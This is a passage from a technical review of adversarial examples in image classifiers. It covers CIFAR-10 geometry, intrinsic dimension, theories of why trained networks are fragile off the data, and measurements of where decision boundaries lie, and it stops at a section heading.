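# Adversarial examples, regions without training data, and the role of model architecture

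## What are adversarial examples, and which parts of input space are empty?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, a program correctly labels a photograph "cat", but after a change to the pixels that a person would struggle to notice, it labels the photograph "truck", often with high confidence. Researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and they still disagree about its cause. One explanation is that a network learns from a finite set of examples, which occupy almost none of the space of possible inputs, and nothing determines how it behaves in the rest of that space. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "empty" means, because the space can be empty of training data in several different ways.

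### One image and a budget

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Each image is a point in a space with 3,072 axes, and the number of axes is called the *ambient dimension* of the data.

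A classifier is a function that takes such a point x and returns one of a fixed list of labels. A neural network does this by computing a probability p(c | x) for each class c and returning the class with the highest one. The *decision boundary* is the set of points at which the answer switches from one class to another. An attacker starts from an image x with the correct label c\* and looks for a perturbation δ, a list of 3,072 small changes, that meets two conditions:

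- the class with the highest p(c | x + δ) is no longer c\*;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, and the double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the change. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) describe the usual norms in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change.

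L2 and L-infinity budgets permit rather different attacks. An L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change a single number from 0 to 1, or shift all 3,072 numbers by about 0.018 each. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. It lets the attacker change every number at once, but none by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps (about 3% of the range), which rules out a single large change. Shifting every number by the full amount gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Both norms are stand-ins for what people can see, which is hard to measure, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*.

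*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The published figures are therefore upper bounds, which a better attack could lower. A network can have high ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy. The baseline in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) is a conventionally trained network that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

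### The 2013 discovery

Deliberately fooling classifiers was already an established subject by 2013. Serban and colleagues trace it to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by rewording it. The surprise in 2013 was how small the change could be. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel value valid. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine, which succeeded on every image they tried. They got AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps. *The Dimpled Manifold Model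 of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the same weakness in 2013.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, that a person could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, chosen by an optimiser, reduced accuracy to zero. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends mostly on its direction, and random sampling around an image will rarely find a harmful direction.

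They also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data. They split the MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves, trained a network on each, and built adversarial examples against one of the networks. When the perturbations were slightly enlarged, the other network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run or one sample of data.

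Szegedy and colleagues (2013) tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which a test set almost never samples but which lie near almost every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which have total length zero on the number line although some lie arbitrarily close to every point. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that one can construct a classifier with such pockets by giving rational numbers the wrong label and irrational numbers the right one, but asked why training would ever produce one. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the high non-linearity of deep networks. They also did not distinguish between two kinds of low-probability image, unusual but genuine photographs and images that no camera would ever produce. Later experiments testing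 the pocket idea have had to separate the two.

The main countermeasure, *adversarial training*, dates from the same period. Each training step searches for a perturbation that raises the network's loss (its measure of error), then trains the network to label the perturbed input correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to generate the perturbations, so the training took less computation.

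### How little of the space the data fills

The CIFAR-10 training set covers a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers that can each take 256 values, so there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, or roughly 10^7398. The training set has 50,000. We can also count every image within the attacker's budget of a training image as covered, since a sensible classifier should treat all of those alike. That adds about 10^3780 images around each training image, but all 50,000 neighbourhoods together still cover only about one part in 10^3613 of the space.

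Nearly all of those possible images are static, which no one needs a classifier to label. The arrangement of the real images matters more. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the intuition that only certain changes to a photograph lead to another photograph. Changing the colour of the background gives another photograph, but changing pixels at random gives something that looks like noise.

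The simplest way to measure this is principal component analysis, which finds the straight-line directions along which a dataset varies most and ranks them by their share of the total variance. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report that 98 components account for 90% of CIFAR-10's variance and 216 account for 95%. Images therefore differ mostly along about 3% of the available directions. The last 5% of the variance is spread over more than 2,800 other directions, so real images vary slightly in those too.

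Principal component analysis can only count flat directions, so it needs three components to describe a curved ribbon, even though the ribbon is a two-dimensional surface. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent ways the data varies locally, two for the ribbon, and researchers usually estimate it from the distances between neighbouring data points. If points fill d dimensions evenly near an image, the chance that its second-nearest neighbour is more than t times as far away as its nearest is t^(−d). The second neighbour is at least 10% further away 83% of the time in two dimensions, but only 15% of the time in twenty. This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be at similar distances. Researchers measure the ratio of the two distances across the dataset and find the d that fits.

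Salvatore and colleagues use this method to estimate about 20 dimensions for the images of a single CIFAR-10 class. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a related estimator on the whole dataset and got between 13 and 26, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They also tested the method on artificial photographs of dogs from an image generator with only 10 adjustable inputs, and the estimates correctly settled around 10.

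These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, ran several estimators on the same raw images of CIFAR-10 birds and cats and got values from 16 to 34. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested common estimators on spheres of known dimension and found that they underestimate it, by more as the true dimension rises. Noise raises the estimates. In the same tests, a six-dimensional sphere measured 5.9 when clean and 10.2 after moderate noise. Newer estimates based on diffusion models (networks that generate images by removing noise step by step) are far higher. Huang and colleagues cite values of 66 to 152 for single MNIST digits, compared with about 14 for the dataset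 from a classical neighbour-based method.

There may be no single correct dimension. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that the local dimension varies significantly with an image's content. This is one reason to treat *data manifold*, the usual name for the set of real inputs, as a loose term. In mathematics, a manifold must have the same dimension everywhere and look locally like ordinary flat space, and nobody has shown that the set of photographs meets these conditions.

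Uncertainty about the intrinsic dimension matters less for adversarial examples, where the relevant quantity is the *codimension*. This is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, and it counts the independent directions that lead away from the data. The codimension is 3,052 if the intrinsic dimension is 20, and would still be 2,872 if the intrinsic dimension were 200, ten times the usual estimate.

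### Three ways for a region to be empty

*Off-manifold* points lie close to real images but are not images that occur in the world. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe a tube around the data manifold that contains every point within ε of a real input. The manifold may have only 20 dimensions, while the tube has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, and a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong at many points in the tube. Collecting more photographs does not fill this region, because photographs land on the manifold or very near it. Almost any small change to an image leads off the manifold, since a perturbation in a random direction has, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along a 20-dimensional manifold.

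However, an attacker does not choose directions at random, and adversarial examples also occur on the manifold, or approximately on it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, so off-manifold space is very unlikely to be the whole explanation for adversarial examples.

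*Sampling gaps* are parts of the real distribution that the training set misses. They contain ordinary photographs that the classifier should handle but that have no training image nearby. More data fills these gaps only slowly, because the number of samples needed to cover a manifold grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 2^20 corners, a little over a million. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so even if each image were at a different corner, more than 99% of the corners would have no image.

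Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, looked for such gaps by measuring how many test images fall inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training images. When they reduced each CIFAR image to 10 random combinations of its pixels, 89% of test images fell inside. With 30 combinations it was 15%, and the share becomes negligible well before the full 3,072 dimensions. The test is strict because the data spans many linear dimensions. Points on a single curve that winds through many dimensions would fail it too, so the result is weak evidence about the data's intrinsic dimension. Falling outside the hull also does little harm by itself, since ordinary networks label about 95% of the same test images correctly. Gaps seem to matter more when an attacker is involved. Zhang and colleagues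 (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, identified *blind spots*, which are valid, correctly classified inputs far from all the training data. Even after adversarial training, an attacker can fool a network with inputs close to these blind spots.

*Far regions* are distant from all data, real or potential. They contain images of static and make up nearly all of the 10^7398 possible images. Networks assign confident labels there too. Machado and colleagues describe "fooling images", which people cannot recognise but a classifier assigns to a class, sometimes with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues produced many such images by starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. For conventionally trained networks, the results still looked like noise.

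Regions far from the data are also well beyond the attacker's reach. The typical L2 distance from any CIFAR-10 image to an image of uniform random noise is at least 16, while changing every pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 moves an image only 1.74. A network that confidently classifies noise as "cat" is making an error, but the noise is not an adversarial example of any photograph. The error helps explain adversarial examples only if the region classified as "cat" extends from the noise to within 1.74 of a photograph of something else.

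## Why does training leave a network unconstrained where there is no data?

Training changes a network's weights only in response to the training examples, so some weights can stay close to their random starting values. Melamed and colleagues identified these weights in the simple case where all the data lies in a flat subspace of the input space. They proved that the remaining random weights make the network sensitive to changes that move an input out of the subspace. Real images do not lie in a flat subspace, so later work has studied what happens when the data varies slightly in every direction.

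### Weights that training never changes

The network in the proof has d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and a single output:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each hidden unit i has a vector wᵢ of d weights, one per input coordinate. These weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each output weight uᵢ is set at random to +1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the wᵢ.

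When gradient descent processes an example x, it adds a multiple of x to each wᵢ. The size of the multiple depends on the network's error and on whether the unit is active. If every training example lies in a subspace P, every adjustment to wᵢ lies in P too, and the part of wᵢ orthogonal to P keeps its starting value.

Suppose one pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. The weight on that pixel is always multiplied by 0, so it doesn't affect the loss, and the gradient of the loss leaves it at its random initial value. If an attacker brightens the pixel, that weight affects the output. Rotating the axes extends this argument to training data that lie in any flat subspace.

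The first theorem gives the size of the effect. Let ℓ be the number of independent directions orthogonal to P (the codimension), and let k be the number of hidden units that are active at an input x in P. The gradient of N at x measures how fast the output changes as x moves. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of this gradient orthogonal to P has length at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

The orthogonal part of the gradient is the sum of the k active units' leftover weights, each multiplied by ±1/√m. This sum has ℓ coordinates, each with variance k/(md), so its squared length is typically about kℓ/(md), and the theorem's lower bound is half of that.

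For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. If we treat the images as lying entirely in the 216 directions that account for 95% of their variance, ℓ, the number of directions orthogonal to them, is 2,856. With half the units active, the bound is about 0.48. Moving a distance of 1 in the most sensitive orthogonal direction then changes the output by at least 0.48, as long as the same units stay active. If the output is 1, a move of about 2 could reverse its sign. By comparison, an input whose coordinates are all around 1 has a length of about 55. The bound depends on the number of hidden units only through the active share k/m, so with half of them active it is the same for a hundred units or a million.

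### One direction for every input

A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues' second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation. It is the sum of the leftover weights of all units with negative output weights, minus the sum for all units with positive output weights. Moving in this direction raises the input to the negative units and lowers the input to the positive ones, so the output falls, and moving the opposite way raises the output. The direction does not depend on x, so the same one can flip the answer for any input in P, and only the distance varies.

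The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which ensures that each unit responds more strongly to its own leftover weights than to the combined leftover weights of the others. With ℓ = 2,856 and d = 3,072, the right-hand side is about 2,730 for eight hidden units and 3,180 for nine, so the theorem covers networks with at most eight. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique.

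The guaranteed distance is also large at this size. It is at most 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current answer. If two of eight units qualify, this bound is about 47 times the output. For an output of 1, that is nearly the length of the input. The theorem is more informative about scaling. If ℓ stays a fixed share of d, the factor √(d/ℓ) stays constant, while the length of a typical input grows with √d. The outputs don't grow that fast, at least for the examples nearest the decision boundary, because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the output rises and training effectively stops.

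### Two ways to shrink the leftover weights

Since the leftover weights keep their starting values, one remedy is to make those values smaller. Melamed and colleagues show that reducing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the orthogonal gradient to 1/√d. For CIFAR-10, this means dividing the initial weights by √(2d), or about 78, which limits the gradient to 0.018. Reversing the sign of an output of 1 would then take a move of about 55, which is as long as the input itself.

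The other remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Fitting the examples counteracts this shrinking only in the directions that the data spans. After T steps, the leftover weights in the orthogonal directions have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T, where η is the step size and λ is the decay rate.

Weight decay can take a long time to shrink the leftover weights. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, each step shrinks them by 0.005%, so shrinking them by the same factor of 78 takes about 87,000 steps, or about 223 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set in batches of 128 images. After 100 passes, they would still be about 14% of their original size. Training schedules usually reduce the step size over time, which slows the decay further.

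Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on three-layer networks, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and, separately, MNIST digits projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. They attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the network's loss. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by larger factors increased the perturbation needed to change the label, both for unrestricted attacks and for those restricted to directions orthogonal to the data subspace. It made almost no difference to attacks within that subspace. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but the projection forces the digits to meet the theorem's main assumption.

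Similarly, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports that larger initial weights made graph neural networks, which classify linked items, easier to attack on two standard datasets.

### Curved data reaches every direction

The proof depends on the subspace being flat. In a flat subspace, a direction orthogonal to the data at one point is orthogonal to it everywhere, so no example adjusts the weights in that direction. This fails for data on a circle in a plane. The vertical direction is orthogonal to the circle at the top but runs along it at the sides, so examples at the sides adjust the vertical weights. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a curved manifold has small adversarial perturbations orthogonal to it.

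CIFAR-10 is closer to the curved case, because its images also vary slightly in the other 2,856 directions. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore does adjust the weights in those directions, but on much weaker evidence.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, analysed data of this kind, with clusters that vary mainly within a low-dimensional subspace and each have a small random offset in all the other directions. They object to the explanation based on leftover weights. If training continues indefinitely, the trained weights grow without limit while the leftover ones stay the same size, so the leftover share of the total goes to zero. They accept that leftover weights matter in practice, since real training stops, but they don't think these weights are the main cause.

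In this model, the network learns the weakness during training. At convergence, each weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, so it includes the clusters' random offsets. These offsets are unrelated to the useful signal and only add a constant to each unit's input during training, but an attacker can change the input along them. The theorem gives upper bounds on the perturbation needed to fool the network. As the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions grows, the bound for off-manifold attacks levels off in the L2 norm and goes to zero in the L-infinity norm, because the attacker can spread the same total change over more coordinates.

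To test this, Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits, which adds input coordinates but no information. Smaller L2 perturbations were enough to fool networks trained on the padded images, and the effect levelled off as the theory predicts. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels. The images' estimated intrinsic dimension stayed around 30, but the networks became more vulnerable as the resolution rose. The second result is weaker evidence because the attacks used a fixed L-infinity budget. The largest images have 25 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the same budget allows an L2 change five times as large.

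In their simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly. This fits Melamed and colleagues' results if the two remedies remove random weights left over from initialization but not the weights that training built from small offsets.

### Slow learning in the directions with little variation

Another possibility is that training would eventually find a robust solution but stops too early. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but a few insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Whether an animal has a beak distinguishes these insects from birds, but this feature varies much less. A network quickly learns to use wing length and only slowly learns to use beaks.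 In the meantime, it may classify nearly everything correctly with a decision boundary very close to some examples.

The delay comes from using one step size for all directions. The loss curves most steeply in the directions where the data varies most, and the step size has to be small enough for those, so training makes little progress in the flatter directions. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions grows with the ratio of the high variance to the low. In CIFAR-10, the 216 main directions have on average about 250 times the variance of the others. If this result applied directly, and the main directions took 1,000 steps to learn, the others would take about 250,000, or about 640 passes through the training set.

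This problem is hard to see in the training loss. The loss falls quickly to a level set by how much the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, and only the slower learning in the low-variance directions can reduce it further. If the overlap is small, the network looks fully trained at that point. If there is no overlap, the high-variance directions are enough for a robust classifier and the problem does not arise.

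Haldar and colleagues therefore argue for second-order optimisers, which also use the curvature of the loss and take longer steps where the loss is flat. Calculating the full curvature takes too much computation for a large network, so they used an approximation called KFAC. They compared it with Adam, a popular optimiser that also adjusts its step sizes, but separately for each weight. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), an overview of optimisers, notes that Adam therefore does not account for correlations between inputs and between units, while KFAC does.

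They trained convolutional networks on unperturbed images for up to 1,000 passes. The loss was close to zero after about 10 passes, but robust accuracy kept rising long afterwards, and it rose faster with KFAC. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the KFAC networks reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. An earlier study had reported 3.5% for ordinary training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used only Adam, for 4,000 passes, and report about 60% robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary training usually gives 0%, and they cite 47% for an adversarially trained network. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network, did not improve.

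The 60% figure is hard to believe without stronger tests. Haldar and colleagues attacked their networks only with PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss. After thousands of training passes at almost zero loss, that gradient can be too small to follow, and the attack may fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Such failures could account for some or all of the rise in robust accuracy.

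Other work suggests that the choice of optimiser matters, but not this much. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that natural datasets contain frequencies that hardly affect accuracy when removed. Training does not determine how a network uses these frequencies, and networks trained with different optimisers differed greatly in their sensitivity to changes in them. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, tested Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. This resembles the remedy that Haldar and colleagues propose, although Muon does not measure curvature. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a mid-sized network had a robust accuracy of 43.9% with Muon, 45.8% with plain stochastic gradient descent and 39.6% with AdamW,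 a variant of Adam. This is only an indirect test, because adversarial training already supplies examples that vary in the neglected directions.

### Filling the space with generated points

*Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the combination of large regions of input space that contain no training data and networks that have many more parameters than they need to fit the data they have. Many different decision boundaries are therefore equally accurate on real images, and some of them pass very close to those images. If the problem is a lack of data, adding data in the empty regions should help.

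To test this, they generated new points by adding random noise to the training images, basing the amount of noise on the average distance between pairs of images. The new points had no labels. Training penalised the network if its output changed sharply between any point, real or generated, and its close neighbours. The aim was to keep the output smooth in the empty regions and so push the decision boundary away from the data.

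The method increased the distance to the boundary, but it combines a smoothness penalty with generated points. To separate their effects, Paknezhad and colleagues applied a stronger penalty on the network's Jacobian (the matrix of all its output gradients) with and without the generated points. The table shows the average size of the smallest successful perturbation they found, as a percentage of the size of the image. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in 10 easily distinguished classes.

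| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.23% | 0.94% |
| Simple smoothness penalty with generated points | 3.29% | 2.21% |
| Jacobian penalty alone | 3.56% | 2.57% |
| Jacobian penalty with generated points | 3.98% | 2.73% |
| Jacobian penalty with noise added inside the network | 4.42% | 4.21% |

Most of the improvement comes from the Jacobian smoothness penalty. Adding the generated points to it increased the distance by a further 12% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Imagenette. Adding noise to the network's internal signals worked better than adding points to the input space. The results support the idea that ordinary training leaves the boundary poorly determined, but they are weak evidence that filling the empty space is the best way to fix this.

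The gains in robust accuracy also varied by dataset. At the budgets tested, the simple penalty with generated points raised robust accuracy against PGD from 1.5% to 43.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.01% to 0.55% on Imagenette. These figures count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they are higher than under the usual measure. The CIFAR-10 network lost about seven percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

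### When the training data itself leads to a fragile network

All these explanations rely on directions in which the data is absent or barely varies. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that gradient descent can produce a fragile network without any such directions. The cause is gradient descent's bias towards wide margins. Many settings of the weights classify every training example correctly, and long training with the usual loss functions tends towards those with small weights. In a linear classifier, this also puts the boundary as far as possible from the data, but in a network with a hidden layer it can put the boundary close to the data.

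Their simplest example has d training points, each on its own axis at a distance of √d from the origin, with half the points in each class. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per point, both give an output of exactly 1 or −1 on every training point:

- In the first network, each unit has a negative bias, a constant that keeps it switched off unless the input is close to its own point. A perturbation has to be larger than √d/2 to affect any other unit. With 3,072 inputs that is about 28.
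- In the second, the weights are half as large and there are no biases. Every training point now sits exactly at the threshold of all the other units. A small move towards all the points of the opposite class switches on half the network at once, and a perturbation of 2√2, or about 2.8, reverses the answer.

The second network has smaller weights, so it is better by the margin criterion, but it is about ten times easier to fool. Vardi and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal points. Every network that gradient descent can converge to is fragile, even though a robust network exists. This holds for any number of hidden units and any initial weights, however small, provided that training reaches zero loss.

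The perturbation is again a single direction that works for every training point, but here it is a weighted sum of the training examples and does not depend on the random initial weights. Melamed and colleagues' direction is a sum of those initial weights, so it would be unrelated between networks that start from different weights, and it cannot explain why Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations also fooled a second network. A direction that depends only on the data can explain transfer between networks trained on the same examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained their networks on separate halves of MNIST, so this explanation also requires the two halves to produce similar directions. That is plausible if networks learn averages over many examples, and *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent does this in two-layer ReLU networks when the data forms clusters.

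The theorem applies only to small datasets. For a network with 3,072 inputs, it covers at most 1,024 training points even if they are exactly orthogonal, and far fewer if they are random. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger datasets, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But they tested robustness only on the training points, and the random labels gave the networks no pattern to learn.

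This result also conflicts with the argument for longer training. Haldar and colleagues expect a fully converged network to resist small perturbations, but Vardi and colleagues prove that it does not when the training data is nearly orthogonal. Both analyses use simplified models of data, and neither closely matches photographs.

### What carries over to deep networks

Part of Melamed and colleagues' argument applies to networks of any depth. If every unit in the first layer is connected to every input, each update to its weights is a multiple of the training example, so the part of those weights orthogonal to the flat subspace containing the data keeps its random initial value. The gradient bound does not extend to deeper networks, because it assumes that the output weights are fixed and equal in size. In a deep network, the later layers are also trained and can amplify or cancel the random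 part.

Even the first part applies less well to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. A typical first-layer filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has only 27 weights. The network applies the same filter at every position in every image. Small patches of photographs vary at least a little in all 27 directions, so training adjusts all the filter's weights.

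Melamed and colleagues' paper gives little direct evidence about deeper networks. They trained a five-layer network on seven points along a line in a plane. With ordinary initial weights, the decision boundary ran close beside the line, but with smaller initial weights or weight decay, it crossed the line almost at a right angle, leaving the points much further from the boundary. This setup is much simpler than a photograph classifier, so the case for deep image networks depends on measuring where their decision boundaries lie.

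## How close do wrong classifications come to real images?

An attacker can typically change a conventionally trained network's answer on a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 perturbation of about 0.3. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, that is about 1.4 brightness steps each. Researchers have proposed two geometric explanations for why wrong answers lie so close to real images. In one, the decision boundary runs alongside the sheet of real images. In the other, the region that a network assigns to each class spreads through almost the whole input space. The measurements behind both confirm that the errors are close, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed shapes.

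### A decision boundary that follows the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* represents real images as a flat sheet at half height inside a cube, with examples of two classes scattered across it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose that a trained network's boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, rather than cutting it between the classes like the vertical wall we might expect. In their model, the boundary bends slightly to pass just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other, and these shallow bends are the "dimples". An attacker can then change an image's classification by moving it a tiny distance up or down, without moving it along the sheet towards real images of the other class.

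Their explanation of how training produces this shape is informal. The boundary starts in a random position, and each misclassified example pulls the nearest part of it towards the sheet. After a few passes through the data the boundary clings to the sheet, and later passes form the dimples. A steep vertical gradient makes the task easier, because the boundary then needs only slight bends to pass each example on the correct side, while a wall would have to wind around every cluster. The same steep gradient puts adversarial examples close by. (In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, the weights orthogonal to the data never change. Here they can, because a sheet at half height gives every unit a non-zero input along the vertical axis.)

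Small two-layer networks trained on points along a line or on a sheet went through both phases. Nobody can plot an image classifier's boundary this way, so Shamir and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average distance from the test images to the boundary. The distance fell rapidly in the first few passes and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the distance would also fall if training simply made the network's output steeper in every direction, so the result doesn't show whether the boundary runs parallel to the data.

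### Attacks on and off the manifold

To test the direction of adversarial perturbations, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They changed each number in the code slightly and recorded how the reconstruction changed. The changes in the reconstruction span a flat approximation of the manifold near that image.

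They then ran PGD, but before each step they projected the gradient either onto the flat approximation, for an on-manifold attack, or onto the directions perpendicular to it, for an off-manifold attack. The attack stopped as soon as the label changed. They did this for MNIST, for the planes and cars in CIFAR-10, and for the goldfish and white sharks in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

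The table shows the average L2 size of the perturbations that Shamir and colleagues found. The last column is a baseline that assumes the boundary is roughly flat near the image. In that case, restricting an attack to k random directions out of n should multiply the distance by √(n/k).

| Dataset | On-manifold directions | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | Expected for as many random directions |
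|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 0.97 |

Forbidding on-manifold directions hardly hindered the attacker, but allowing only those directions made the perturbations four to six times as large. On CIFAR-10, the average on-manifold perturbation was slightly larger than 1.74, the maximum that a budget of 8/255 allows.

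However, most of this gap comes from the number of directions. An attacker with only 128 random directions on CIFAR-10 would also need a perturbation about five times as large. On-manifold attacks needed somewhat larger perturbations than this random baseline on CIFAR-10, slightly smaller ones on ImageNet, and much smaller ones on MNIST. If the boundary ran parallel to the manifold, on-manifold attacks should need far larger perturbations than the random baseline on all three datasets.

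The angles also support the idea that a high codimension matters, but they don't show that training lays the boundary along the data. On CIFAR-10, roughly 3% of an unrestricted perturbation's squared length lay along the manifold, compared with 4% for a random direction. The figures were about 3% and 2% on ImageNet, and 7% and 2% on MNIST. The perturbations are therefore nearly perpendicular to the manifold, as the model predicts, but so are random directions.

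The estimate of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the size of the perturbations they studied (0.3). They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would imply a distance of about 0.55 if it is an average over pixel values. Both distances are larger than 0.3, so they measured the manifold's directions at a point further from the image than the adversarial example was.

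On-manifold perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 looked meaningful, for example shortening a plane's wings to make it more like a bird, while off-manifold ones looked like noise. This favours their reading, but the difference comes partly from the method, since an autoencoder trained on photographs tends to produce picture-like changes.

### Many directions lead to the boundary

A single sheet beside the data is too simple a picture of the decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to search for the boundary point nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, then perpendicular to both, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. For the conventionally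 trained network, the perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction.

If the boundary between each pair of classes were flat, this search could find at most nine such directions, one for each wrong class. It found 50, so the boundary curves around the image. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the 50 and mostly found the boundary at similar distances. However, they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values, which were up to 60% of the sample for the conventional network. The boundary may therefore be farther from the image overall than the averages suggest.

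Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The choice between two ResNet designs mattered much less than the training method.

### Everything a network calls "cat"

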